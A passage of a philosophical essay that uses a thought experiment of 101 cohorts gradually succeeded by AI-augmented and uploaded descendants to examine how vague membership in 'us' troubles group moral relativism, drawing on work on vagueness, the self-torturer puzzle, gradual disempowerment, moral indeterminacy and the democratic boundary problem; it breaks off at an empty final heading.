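The philosopher Delia Graff Fara defended such a theory in "Shifting Sands" (2000), arguing that what vague words apply to depends on our interests. A "child", for example, is someone whose degree of immaturity is significant to the speaker, so a cinema manager and a paediatrician may draw the line at different ages without either being wrong. Fara also explained why we can't find the boundary in a sorites series. When we compare two neighbouring cases, their similarity becomes important to us and we treat them alike, so the boundary is never between the two we are looking at. Cohorts 37 and 38 seem to belong together when we consider them, as do cohorts 61 and 62, but no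 single boundary has to fit both judgments.

In cohort 50, a woman organising care for her elderly relatives might include only the last ten cohorts in "us". If she were writing a history of her people, she might include the last 40. On an interest-relative theory, each use can be precise enough to give a verdict, and the two verdicts are opposite. This reduces indeterminacy, but it also makes the truth of what people say depend on their interests. A politician who wanted replacing humans to be permissible could try to get voters to think about care instead of history, and it is hard to accept that this could make replacing humans permissible.

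Diana Raffman's theory gives the psychology of judging a larger role. Her paper *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* discusses evidence that speakers apply the same colour word differently depending on the order in which they see samples, even when the samples and lighting stay the same. Raffman suggests that vague words need this flexibility to apply to things that vary along a scale. She concludes that if colours are the properties that ordinary colour words name, they can't be physical or otherwise objective.

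An objectivist about colour could reply that facts can be stable even when judgments about them are not. A bath has only one temperature, even if it feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water. This reply is less convincing for "us", because a relativist who thinks that recognition makes people members has nothing like a thermometer to check who belongs.

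### Does the order matter?

Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, tested for order effects in two studies. Participants classified coloured squares in a moving sorites series, near the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. The experimenters were looking for hysteresis, in which people keep using the word they started with for longer. Someone who started with green squares would then call some squares "green" that she would have called "blue" if she had started with blue ones.

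They found the reverse, which psychologists call enhanced contrast. People tended to stop using the first colour name early. This happened when they chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about a single name, but not when they matched colours without naming them. So the effect seems to be more about how people use words than about what they see.

Egré and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a strict and a tolerant use of each word. A borderline square is both green and blue in the tolerant sense but neither in the strict sense, so the order could affect what people say.

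If "one of us" behaved like these words, the direction in which people went through the chain would matter. Suppose that the judgments in one direction change at cohort 40 and those in the other at cohort 60 (made-up figures):

| Pattern | Cohorts 41 to 59, starting from cohort 0 | Cohorts 41 to 59, starting from cohort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | Us | Not us |
| Enhanced contrast | Not us | Us |

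The colour results suggest that people who live through a slow succession, and so follow the changes in order, might stop saying "us" sooner than those who foresee it. Many people would expect the opposite, a pattern resembling hysteresis, in which those who live through the succession get used to each change and go on saying "us" for longer.

This is a long extrapolation. Participants in a colour experiment have no loyalty to green squares, and their eyes don't change during the series, whereas in the chain the judges change along with the people they judge. Except for a few long-lived uploads, nobody would see the whole series. Someone who grew up in cohort 50 would start in the middle, with neighbours who seemed normal to her. People who foresee the succession may skip the intermediate steps and compare cohort 0 directly with cohort 100.

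Researchers could test part of this by describing the cohorts to different participants from first to last, from last to first or in random order, and asking which ones belong to "us". If "us" means everyone since cohort 0, even a large difference in where the groups end the community would not change the verdict on replacement unless it moved that end past cohort 80, where rule N loses its majority. A relativist would then need a reason to trust one order more than another.

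## What should people do when each step seems acceptable but the verdict is unsettled?

Some people who firmly oppose replacing humans with AI could accept very slow change through a long series of small improvements, as long as each generation came from the one before and endorsed the one after. Our descent from apes was slow in this way, and hardly anyone regrets it. These people would still reject a sudden replacement, even by successors kinder and cleverer than we are.

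This view leaves each decision to people who can understand it. The members of cohort 37 in the chain know their neighbours in cohort 38 and can judge whether they are better off, whereas nobody today can form much of an opinion about cohort 100. We can call the reasoning behind it the endorsement argument:

1. Each cohort, on reflection, approves of raising the next.
2. If each cohort approves of raising the next, the whole succession is acceptable.
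3. Therefore the whole succession is acceptable.

Unlike the inheritance argument, this argument doesn't require cohort 100 to be "us", so it might help a relativist who has given up looking for the community's boundary. Its weak point is the second premise. A grandmother can approve of how her daughter lives, and the daughter of how her son lives, while the grandmother is appalled by her grandson. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary number, that each cohort approves of the next ten cohorts and no later ones. Every cohort then approves of the next, but nobody before cohort 90 approves of cohort 100.

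### Ten million dollars and a lot of pain

The same trouble can arise for a single person, so different tastes between generations can't be its only cause. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. As White (2015) describes the case in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. Each week the man may stay where he is or advance the dial by one, and each advance earns him $10,000. He may never turn it back. At the start of each week he can try out different settings, so he knows what the higher ones are like.

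At every setting he has a good reason to advance, because he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. If he always advances, he reaches setting 1000 after about 19 years with $10 million, in so much pain that he would give back all the money to turn the device off. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, so his preferences are circular even though each seems reasonable.

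The man approves of 1,000 steps in a row, with full information and under no pressure, and still ends up worse off than when he started. So even if every cohort approved of the next after careful thought, we couldn't infer that the succession was acceptable. Each new implant might prevent some illness but also reduce something its users valued, by too little for anyone to notice. Both the benefits and the losses would add up over a hundred cohorts.

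A defender of endorsement can reply that the comparison is unfair, because the self-torturer has to live with the pain and regrets it, while nobody in the chain is in that position. Each cohort got what it wanted. Cohort 100 is presumably content, since none of its members supports rule N, the rule against replacing humans, and they owe their existence to the steps that cohort 0 might have refused. If no cohort is wronged, it is hard to see any grounds for complaint.

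This reply is partly right. The self-torturer's final state is worse by his own standards, whereas cohort 100 may be worse only by the standards of people who died long ago. A relativist can't dismiss cohort 100's contentment as a mistake. But nobody wrongs the self-torturer either, and he has still chosen badly, so a series of choices isn't shown to be good just because it has no victim. People in cohort 0 may also have a stake in what happens after they die, as Thompson argues people do in their reputations and grandchildren. And a cohort's approval usually means only that most of its members approve. If each cohort has 100 members and 95 of them approve of the next step, 500 people object over the whole chain.

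The self-torturer clearly should advance a few times and stop before the pain gets bad, but it is hard to explain why he should stop at any particular setting when the next one is better. White reports that the usual answer is that he should choose a stopping point at the beginning and stick to it. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan remains binding if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including the man's later preferences. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks it is irrational to abandon a plan if you can foresee that you will regret doing so.

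Neither answer carries over easily to the chain. Cohort 0 can't anticipate what cohort 40 will prefer, and cohort 40 has no reason to expect regret if its descendants will like what they become. White has a more general objection. If the man never makes a plan, but just assumes that he will stop in time and then doesn't, he has made the same mistake as someone who abandoned a plan.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the mistake in the whole series rather than in any one step. They say that the self-torturer has a vague project, to live without too much pain. Writing a good book is also a vague project. An author has to spend many mornings at her desk, but no particular morning is essential to the book, so she can fail to write it without ever skipping a morning that was necessary. Similarly, the self-torturer can fail at his project although no single turn of the dial was irrational.

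"Remaining human" looks like a vague project, and this explains how a people could fail at it without any cohort taking a clearly wrong step. But the project must belong to someone. The self-torturer is one man throughout, whereas the vagueness of "us" leaves open whether the 101 cohorts are one community with a shared project.

White's own solution is that the man's choices should follow a plan that it would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the start, whether or not he did. Applied to the chain, this means cohort 40 should ask where it would have been reasonable for cohort 0 to stop. The question is useful even if cohort 0 never considered it. But a relativist will ask whether "reasonable" means reasonable by the standards of cohort 0 or cohort 40.

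### Approving of what one depends on

The self-torturer can at least choose freely each week. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that generations living with ever more capable AI would be as free. They are concerned with people losing influence over their civilisation, which could happen without anyone becoming an upload or a hybrid. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would have less need to keep people educated, healthy or content.

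This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and young people have less reason to train for work that machines will soon take over. Kulveit and colleagues expect such pressures to reinforce each other, as when a company that profits from replacing its staff spends some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion. They conclude that people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible" even without a sudden takeover.

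Refusing a change becomes harder as other people accept it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that large parts of culture might become accessible only through AI, much as we need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Parents in cohort 30 might prefer not to give their daughter an implant, but find that the local school teaches through implants and doctors no longer train to treat people without them. They may sincerely approve of the implant for her, given the alternatives, but this is little evidence about whether they approve of a world that has left them with these alternatives.

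Culture also shapes the preferences it reflects. If AI systems write most of the stories, give most of the advice and keep people company, they influence what people will approve of next. Cohort 60's approval of cohort 61 would then be weak evidence that the step was good, just as a company's sales are weak evidence that people need its product if it has spent heavily on making them want it.

We should be careful with this objection, because if dependence and upbringing were enough to invalidate approval, nobody would ever have approved of anything freely. Every generation has tools it can't do without, and every child learns what to value from somebody. Kulveit and colleagues themselves accept that human preferences are largely products of culture, and point out that modern ideas of individual freedom would have made little sense to many earlier societies.

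A better test is whether people could still have refused and got their way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in degrees, groups can have it as well as individuals, and someone can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. People can lose control by becoming unable to change goals they have already set. By this standard, the parents in cohort 30 might control which implant their daughter gets but not whether children have implants, so their approval carries some weight in the first decision but very little in the second.

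How fast this freedom would shrink is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a few decades, people would have time to notice what they had come to depend on, and perhaps to build schools and clinics that worked without it.

### Deciding when there is no fact to find

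Even people who are free to refuse may not know whether they should, and more information may not help them. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, asks what guidance a moral theory can give when it is indeterminate what someone ought to do. In his main example, a man tells Mary at a party that he will vote for her, then learns that her rival Fred has much better policies. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was rather drunk, so this is a borderline promise. If it was a promise, he ought to vote for Mary. He knows all the facts, but they don't settle what he ought to do, and he still has to vote.

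Williams considers three kinds of advice. If epistemicism is right, the man can treat the question like any other uncertainty and weigh the risks. Williams sees a special problem with this for moral words, because epistemicists assume that a word's boundary shifts with how people use it. If another society used "permissible" quite differently from us, we would think we disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that their word meant something else. This is less of a problem for the chain, where the vague words are "us" and "human".

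If truth comes in degrees, the man should choose whichever option is permissible to the highest degree. Williams thinks this is the best advice available to those who give up classical logic. For succession, it implies that as long as stopping is clearly permissible, people should never take a step whose permissibility is unsettled, however much good it would do.

Williams himself defends a third proposal, which he calls mind-making. Under it, a person may do anything that isn't determinately wrong, but he has to make up his mind about the unsettled question rather than pick an option at random. If the man votes for Mary, he judges that what he said was a promise and resolves to treat similar words as a promise in future. Nobody can criticise his vote without taking sides on the same unsettled question.

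He may still feel uneasy, and Williams thinks he should. The man now believes voting for Fred would have been wrong, and he knows he could just as easily have decided to do it. He reached his judgment by an unreliable method, like someone who gets a good cup of coffee from an unreliable machine. A conscientious person therefore avoids such decisions where possible, choosing a clearly permissible option over one that is only arguably permissible.

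So both the degree theorist and Williams would advise a cohort to stop when stopping is clearly permissible. But stopping may not be clearly permissible. Suppose the next implant would protect children from dementia in old age. A community that forbids replacing humans probably also forbids neglecting children, and withholding the implant could be a borderline case of neglect. Stopping and continuing are then both arguably wrong, and the cohort has to make up its mind.

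### Four policies for the chain

To compare some simpler policies, suppose that replacing humans is clearly wrong by the community's standards, but that "human" is vague. The last human cohort could be any from 30 to 50, so there are 21 admissible boundaries. A cohort breaks rule N if it raises the first successors who aren't human. Raising cohort 30 is then clearly allowed, and by the time cohort 51 is raised, the people have clearly broken the rule. In between, whether they have broken it depends on the boundary.

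| Policy | Last cohort people raise | Boundaries on which humans have by then been replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Treat unsettled steps as permitted | 50 | 20 of 21 |
| Treat unsettled steps as forbidden | 30 | 0 of 21 |
| Choose cohort 40 as the limit and keep to it | 40 | 10 of 21 |
| Take only steps that people can reverse | Depends on what they can reverse | Depends on where they stop |

**Treating unsettled steps as permitted** respects people's freedom and avoids blaming them when nobody can show they did wrong. Its main fault is that it ignores the difference between an act that is clearly acceptable and one that is only arguably acceptable. Williams gives the example of someone who has promised to bring a bowerbird something blue and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. It is indeterminate whether bringing the fork would keep the promise, but he should obviously bring the spoon.

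The policy also lets people go all the way to cohort 50, by which time humans have been replaced on every admissible boundary but one, and it may not stop them there. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) describes a case in which a man called Alpha enters a machine, a man called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha can pay $100 now to get Omega a fortune. Williams argues that if identity is what matters in survival, someone who always paid in such cases would be treating indeterminate survival as definite survival. Likewise, a people that always treated borderline successors as human would be treating them as clear cases. For a relativist who thinks that practice helps fix a community's standards, treating successors this way could change who is human by those standards. Cohort 50 would then be a clear case and cohort 51 a borderline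 one.

**Treating unsettled steps as forbidden** applies to vagueness the familiar idea that if it is wrong to cause something, it is also wrong to risk causing it. This is attractive when the possible loss is enormous and permanent. But the policy forbids raising cohort 31, which would replace humans on only one of the 21 boundaries, even if the step would spare every child in that cohort a serious disease. It would also be unclear where to stop, because the line between clearly human and arguably human is vague too, and the most cautious people would always want to stop a little earlier. And where both action and inaction are arguably wrong, as with the implant against dementia, the policy forbids both, and Williams points out that no one can follow advice to do neither.

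**Choosing a limit and keeping to it** prevents the drift that ruins the self-torturer. It also prevents a different mistake, which Williams illustrates by continuing the story of Alpha. After Alpha invests his $100, the broker returns and offers him $50 to cancel the deal, so that Omega gets nothing. Investing makes sense if Alpha is Omega, and cancelling makes sense if he isn't. Each choice is permissible by itself, but someone who makes both has lost $50 for nothing, whoever Omega is. If Alpha made each choice by a fair coin flip, this would happen a quarter of the time.

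Williams suggests that Alpha should keep track of which boundaries his choices rule out. Each choice rules out any boundary that would make it a mistake, and his later choices should fit the boundaries that remain. A community could make Alpha's mistake on a larger scale. It might spend a fortune on a library for cohort 45 because cohort 45 will be "us", and then sell the building at half price because cohort 45 won't be. It would avoid this waste if it kept to one boundary.

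The limit is still arbitrary, and people in cohort 40 will see no relevant difference between their own children and the ones they are not supposed to raise. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and denies that rationality has basic requirements on how a person's choices at different times must fit together (essentially diachronic norms). If she is right, Alpha's past choice doesn't by itself bind him. Her objection is even stronger against a limit that cohort 0 chose for cohort 40, whose members took no part in the choice.

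Perhaps a convention could settle a verdict that a private resolution can't. In "Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention" (2016), Tom Dougherty argues that moral indeterminacy gives people reason to resolve it, because it makes deciding painful beforehand and leaves them unsure afterwards whether to blame anyone. They can resolve it with their normative powers, which are abilities to change what people owe each other, for instance by making a promise or giving up a claim. Suppose it is unclear how long a neighbour may keep a borrowed ladder. If the people in the street agree on a week, even though nothing already made that the right limit, someone who keeps the ladder for ten days has clearly done wrong.

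This is a good account of how an arbitrary line can come to matter morally, but it works best among people who can all take part. The neighbours can bind themselves and give up their own claims, but they can't make promises on behalf of people who will live in the street in a thousand years. Cohort 0 can likewise promise not to go beyond a certain point during its own lifetime, and ask its children to renew the promise, but it can't make that promise for cohort 40. Cohort 40 also can't release itself from whatever it may owe to cohort 0, since only cohort 0 could give up that claim.

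**Taking only reversible steps** seems to avoid the need to draw a line. The self-torturer is in trouble largely because he may never turn the dial back. If he could, he would return to a comfortable setting when the pain became too bad. A community might therefore allow any change that later cohorts could undo, such as an implant that surgeons can remove without harm, and forbid the rest.

But steps that people can reverse one at a time may be irreversible together. Cohort 38 could raise children with the same brains as cohort 37, because cohort 37 is still there to help. By cohort 60, nobody may remember how to bring up a child whose brain is entirely alive, and the hospitals and schools for such children may have closed. No one could easily tell which step had made the change irreversible. If each step had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that people could still go back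 would be about 61% after 50 steps and 37% after 100.

People may also lose the wish to go back before they lose the ability. In the main chain, support for rule N has fallen to 30% by cohort 60, so a way back that still works might go unused. Some changes can't be reversed even if people want to. A cohort can remove its own implants, but it can't undo creating new people, and it shouldn't treat them as a failed experiment.

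Of the four, an agreed limit seems to have the most manageable faults, particularly if people set it early in the unsettled range and keep their steps reversible until they reach it. They could then discover that the limit was badly placed before anything was beyond repair, though somebody would still have to choose where to put it.

### Who may draw the line?

If "we" try to decide together who counts as "us", we face what political theorists call the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in a 1983 essay that democratic methods can't solve it, because a vote on who belongs to the people needs a list of voters, and drawing up that list already decides who belongs.

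This problem has practical consequences in the village that disagrees about care homes. Suppose the villagers vote on whether the ten summer returners belong. The 52 who condemn care homes want to keep the returners out, because they would give the other side a majority, and the 48 who accept care homes want to let them in. If only clear members vote, they exclude the returners by 52 to 48, but if the returners vote too, they win admission by 58 to 52. Either electorate would confirm that it was the right one, so we can't use the result to decide which of them should have voted.

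A popular alternative is to give a say to everyone whom the decision affects. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), Robert Goodin argues that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. To avoid the circle, he argues, we would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean giving virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything. Goodin thinks this is the right principle, but he recognises that it may be impracticable and discusses what we might do instead.

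Goodin's circle is especially hard to escape in gradual succession, because the decision affects who will exist. Rule N has 90% support if only cohort 0 votes, but only 40.5% if all 101 cohorts could vote. Cohorts 1 to 100 are also not the only people the decision might affect, since there might be 100 cohorts of ordinary humans instead if cohort 0 stopped the chain at once. Suppose those humans would support rule N as strongly as cohort 0 does. Support would then be about 65% in an electorate that included cohort 0 and both sets of possible descendants. We can't determine from the idea of affected interests how many other possible futures to include.

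Only people who are alive can draw a line, and that gives them some claim to do so. Even if they did nothing, they would shape the future. People already draw such lines for others. Adults set the voting age at 18, although judgment develops gradually, and 17-year-olds had no vote on it. We tolerate this partly because nearly all 17-year-olds will soon be able to vote and can then try to change the rule.

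The comparison suggests that any line present people draw for their successors should be provisional and give uploads a way to earn a say, which would make them more like the 17-year-olds. If the line permanently denied uploads a say because they had no say in drawing it, they would have no way to correct it. Some people will object that the newcomers might use their votes to abolish the protection of humans. That risk is real, particularly because people can copy uploads easily, and a community could sensibly limit how quickly new voters may change that protection.

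Cohort 0 has few borderline members, so it is fairly clear who would vote, but it knows very little about what later steps will be like. Cohort 45 would know much more, but who belongs to it is disputed. Cohort 0 would need less foresight to decide on a procedure, such as how many cohorts must confirm a step before it becomes final, than to decide which brains are human.

A group relativist also can't use the principle that everyone affected should have a say to pick the right group from a neutral position, because that principle is itself a moral claim. People in cohort 0 may still draw their line by their own standards and explain it to their children as well as they can. If cohort 60 then redraws it by its own standards, the relativist can call this wrong by cohort 0's standards, but can't say that cohort 60 had less authority to draw a line than cohort 0 did.

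## Does vague membership count against group relativism?

Relativists may seem to have lost the argument with objectivists if they can't say whether cohort 0 or cohort 60 had more authority to draw the boundary of "us". If moral truth depends on a group, relativists should give an account of that group. The account needn't be perfectly precise, but it should be precise enough to answer the most important moral questions, and whether humans should let themselves be replaced is surely one of them.

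Existing accounts don't manage this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that choosing the relevant group is itself a morally significant question, and that there seems to be no objective map dividing the world into such groups. Copp (1992), in *The Concept of a Society*, reports that some philosophers find the concept of a society unacceptably vague. The biologist Mark Moffett tries to make it more precise in *A Society as a Clearly Membered Enduring Territory Holding Group* (2025), which requires a society to have a way for members to tell who belongs, a membership that can last for generations, and control over a shared space. According to *What is a Society* (2025), shared culture and cooperation can't distinguish societies from other associations, so membership has to rest on shared perceptions of belonging. This works well for most societies today, but cohort 0 and cohort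 100 might perceive belonging differently, and they never meet to compare their perceptions.

A relativist can answer that vague membership does no harm unless the admissible groups differ in their standards. In a gradual succession they may well differ, because bodies and opinions can change together. In the main chain, the people whose membership is most doubtful are also the least likely to support rule N, the rule against replacing humans, so whoever draws the boundary of "us" can decide whether the group supports the rule.

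### Borderline cases for everyone

The relativist's most natural defence is that other moral theories are vague too. Objectivists all use words such as "person", "conscious" and "harm", which have borderline cases. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives the example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is hard to believe that there is an exact second at which looking away becomes wrong.

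Schoenfield argues that such cases are especially awkward for a robust moral realist, who thinks that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties are part of the world's deep structure, whatever anyone thinks about them. The vagueness could come from our language, our ignorance or the world itself, and she tries to rule out the first two.

The vagueness might come from language, because speakers have never settled what "permissible" covers. Schoenfield imagines a community called Liberal, which uses the word slightly more generously than we do and applies it to looking away for 50 seconds. On what she calls the shifty view, people in Liberal speak truly when they call this permissible, because their word has a slightly different meaning. She thinks this view cannot make sense of moral deliberation. In her example, Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150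 days would be permissible when a linguistic anthropologist gives them a survey of how their neighbours use the word. They spend the night studying the data, work out that the neighbours' usage covers the abortion, and stop worrying. Such data could settle whether a man is bald, but it seems absurd that it could settle a moral question.

On the rigid view, small differences in usage don't change what "permissible" refers to, so people in Liberal speak falsely. Something other than usage must then fix the word's meaning. Perhaps one property is more natural to refer to than its rivals, or plays a special role in practical reasoning. But if whatever fixes the meaning picks out exactly one precise property, "permissible" isn't vague. If it leaves several candidates that even perfect agreement among speakers couldn't narrow down, the vagueness doesn't come from language.

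Schoenfield thinks that explaining vagueness as ignorance of a sharp line also fails. Williamson says we can't find the line because it would have been somewhere else if people had used the word slightly differently, and this brings back the shifty view. She concludes that if robust realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness is "ontic", meaning that it would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

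Many philosophers find ontic vagueness hard to accept, and not everyone thinks realists must accept it. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) objects that the argument against the shifty view assumes linguistic data could settle an indeterminate moral question. Wen offers a shifty account meant to suit a more modest realism, and *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* argues that recent attacks on the epistemicist approach fail. Vagueness is also a problem outside realism. *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* argues that expressivists, who take moral claims to express attitudes rather than describe facts, can't account for it adequately.

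Group relativists can explain Darryl's case more easily. They think a community's standards make acts right or wrong, so if his community has never settled whether a parent may look away for 31 seconds, there is no further fact to know. They don't have to claim that the world itself is fundamentally vague. They can also treat an anthropologist's survey of moral opinions as relevant, since those opinions at least partly determine the standards.

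Schoenfield's argument against the shifty view also threatens any relativist who lets the ordinary use of "us" pick out the reference group. Suppose a lexicographer surveys people late in the chain and tells them that their use of "us" covers everyone up to cohort 79, so rule N has a majority and replacing humans is wrong. Had they used the word a little more generously, it would have covered cohort 80 too, and rule N would have lost its majority. As in Cheryl's case, it is hard to believe that such a small difference in usage could settle whether replacing humans is wrong.

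### How far the vagueness spreads

Another difference is that vagueness can affect which standard applies under relativism, whereas under realism it affects how a standard applies.

Suppose the limit on how long Darryl may look away could reasonably fall anywhere from 30 to 40 seconds. Moving it by one second changes the verdict only on lapses close to the limit, and looking away for five minutes is wrong wherever in that range the limit falls. But if the end of the community moves from cohort 79 to cohort 80, rule N is no longer one of its standards, which changes the verdict on everything that only rule N forbids, including the clearest cases of replacement. So if the community could reasonably end anywhere from cohort 60 to cohort 90, it is indeterminate whether it would be wrong to replace every human on Earth with machines.

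This contrast is real, but it has limits. If all the cohorts condemn murder, then killing people to make room for successors is wrong wherever the community's boundary lies. Peaceful replacement, in which everyone lives out a full life and leaves no human children, remains unsettled. The realist's vagueness can also affect many cases at once. Suppose a realist thinks we may delete only minds that aren't conscious, and it is indeterminate whether silicon minds are conscious. It is then unsettled whether we may delete any of a billion uploads, even though the principle is clear.

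So the relativist is right that everyone has to accept some moral vagueness, and can explain some of it with fewer assumptions than a robust realist can. But the relativist, unlike the realist, has to find out who "we" are before knowing which principle to apply.

### Relative to each person

One way to avoid deciding where the community ends is to make moral truth relative to individuals. "Replacing humans is wrong" would then be true relative to the 40% of cohort 50 who support rule N and false relative to most of the rest, though a few may have no settled view.

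The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the drawbacks of retreating from group relativism to individual relativism. Individual relativism gives up the idea that moral truth is shared, even if it isn't universal, which many relativists consider a chief advantage of their view. It also makes it harder to explain what authority a person's values have over her, beyond the fact that she accepts them. People sometimes decide that their own values were mistaken, which suggests that they expect morality to depend on more than what they accept.

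Uploading and copying make the individual vague as well. The relativist can go by the standards a person has when she makes a judgment, so whether someone survives gradual uploading matters only when she looks back. If an upload condemns a decision made before the uploading, it may be unclear whether she is criticising herself or someone else.

It is harder to say what counts as part of a person at a given moment. Suppose a man in cohort 50 does half of his thinking in an implant, and his living brain makes him uneasy about replacing humans. The manufacturer updates the implant overnight, and it then leads him to conclude that replacement is fine. If the implant is part of him, his standards may have changed. If it is a tool, the manufacturer has tampered with his source of advice, and his standards may be unchanged. Knowing all the facts about the brain and the implant might not settle which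 description is right.

Copying raises a similar question about how many people there are. Imagine an upload who makes 1,000 copies of herself every morning and merges their memories every night. At noon, 600 copies think that replacing humans is permissible and 400 think it is wrong. We could describe them as one person with conflicting opinions or as 1,000 people, each with a definite opinion. An individual relativist would have to know which description is correct, and that may depend on how much the nightly merging matters.

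Such questions rarely arise for present-day humans, because each of us has one brain and nobody can copy it. Individual relativism therefore avoids the vague boundary of the community early in the chain, but the boundary of the individual becomes vague once implants and uploads are common. Individual relativism also helps little when a cohort has to decide together whether to raise successors, because the cohort needs more than a list of 100 personal answers.

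### Only the humans alive today

A relativist could instead define "we" permanently as the humans alive today. "Wrong" would then mean wrong by our standards, no matter who uses the word or when. Since 90% of cohort 0 supports rule N, replacing humans would be equally wrong in cohorts 10 and 90. No generation could make it permissible by raising children who see nothing wrong with it. This is stricter than letting each speaker's own group supply the standards, because speakers in cohort 90 would have to use ours.

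Fixing the group in this way removes most of the vagueness about membership, because Cohort 0 has few borderline members and it doesn't matter for this purpose whether later cohorts belong with us. The remaining vagueness is mostly in the rule itself. Our standards may not determine whether someone with a 40% artificial brain is human, or how slowly one population can take the place of another before "replace" is the wrong word, because nobody has yet had to decide. This is vagueness about how a standard applies, so the relativist is now no worse off than the realist.

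Fixing the group at the present date has two problems. First, the date looks arbitrary. If people in a slaveholding society had fixed the group in 1750, their descendants would have had to keep calling slavery permissible. Our only reason for choosing the present is that we live in it, and cohort 60 could say the same about its own time. Second, cohort 60 would probably coin another word for what its own standards forbid and use that word when it mattered.

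The other problem is that the humans alive today aren't a single community. If *What is a Society* is right that membership depends on shared perceptions of belonging, they form many societies. Pooling all their opinions would give one standard for everyone, so the village and the city could no longer both be right about care homes, and the view would lose what made it relativist. A relativist could instead fix each society separately as it is today, but then there may be as many verdicts on replacement as there are societies. Some societies, like the village with its summer returners, also already have boundaries that are hard to draw.

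### Needs instead of opinions

In the views discussed so far, a group's standards depend on its members' opinions. The philosopher David Copp bases them on the society's needs. *Morality in a Natural World*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his rough definition, on which an act is wrong if it is ruled out by the system of standards that would do most to help "the relevant society" meet its needs. Copp's *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* compares wrongness with weight, since an act can be wrong relative to one society and not another, just as an object's weight differs between Earth and Mars.

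On this theory, people can be mistaken about their own morality. Copp's example is a society that firmly rejects birth control but would meet its needs better by permitting it. Support for rule N could therefore fall from 90% to nothing, and that alone would not change whether the rule is justified. Some of the theory's verdicts also don't depend on where the society's boundary lies. Copp thinks that all societies have the same needs, and Copp (1998) argues that his relativism is compatible with moral universals. A rule that is justified for every society is justified for "us", whoever that includes. A ban on killing one's neighbours is a good candidate for such a rule.

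Peaceful succession is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Copp's view that every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. Suppose a town has 10,000 people and each generation of humans is 70% as large as the last. After five generations, there are about 1,680 humans (10,000 × 0.7^5). The townspeople make up the difference by raising AI heirs, who do the work, keep the institutions running and look after the old. The system of cooperation works very well, but the town's population is still 10,000 only if the heirs belong to the town. Otherwise it has fallen by 83%.

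We therefore can't tell whether a moral code that encourages AI heirs meets the town's need for a stable population until we know whether the heirs are members. Copp's requirement is sensible, but it presupposes an answer to that question. We can't assume that only human births count, because towns have always kept up their numbers partly through immigration. Doing the work can't be enough for membership either, since a town that replaced its people with unthinking machines would be empty.

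Being protected by a society's moral code is separate from belonging to that society. Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, allows that members of other societies, and even animals, might have a moral status of their own. The last humans might therefore have claims on cohort 90 even if they no longer belonged to its society.

Needs may also change along the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* lists food and drink, bodily security and companionship among the needs that seem to matter morally. An upload needs electricity instead of food, and protection from deletion as well as from assault. It might not need company. In a hundred steps, the chain could lead to a world whose people are so unlike us that they thrive under different rules. Copp considers such a world when discussing David Braybrooke's related theory,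 and says that a different set of rules would presumably apply there.

### If human nature changes

David Wong's relativism also limits what can count as a true morality, but his limits come from human nature and the circumstances of human life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Wong thinks that morality has to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish. Since most people are somewhat self-interested, any plausible morality will include reciprocity, or returning good for good. People also need to develop an effective identity and the ability to act on it. They can do this only in personal settings such as the family, so a true morality can't be wholly impersonal. Several moralities can meet these conditions, and a society's culture selects among them.

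These limits rest on facts that the technologies of succession might change. If engineers gave people a strong concern for everyone else, cooperation might no longer depend on reciprocity. If an upload began life with a complete adult character, it might not need a family to acquire one. Wong could say that the limits apply only to beings with our nature, so they stop applying somewhere along the chain, but at no particular cohort. Or he could say that each population's morality has to suit its own nature. Then every cohort has limits, but cohort 40 can influence cohort 41's limits by deciding what its children are like, and human nature constrains morality much less if people can redesign it to fit the morality they prefer.

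Even while human nature stays the same, Wong's limits probably don't settle whether peaceful replacement is wrong. He thinks different true moralities often share values but rank them differently. One might prioritize continuing a human way of life and another letting parents choose what their children will be, and both could promote cooperation and flourishing. The choice between them then depends on a particular society's culture. His limits are more useful for ruling out the worst kinds of succession, such as one in which a few people profit from making everyone else helpless.

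### Accepting that there is no answer

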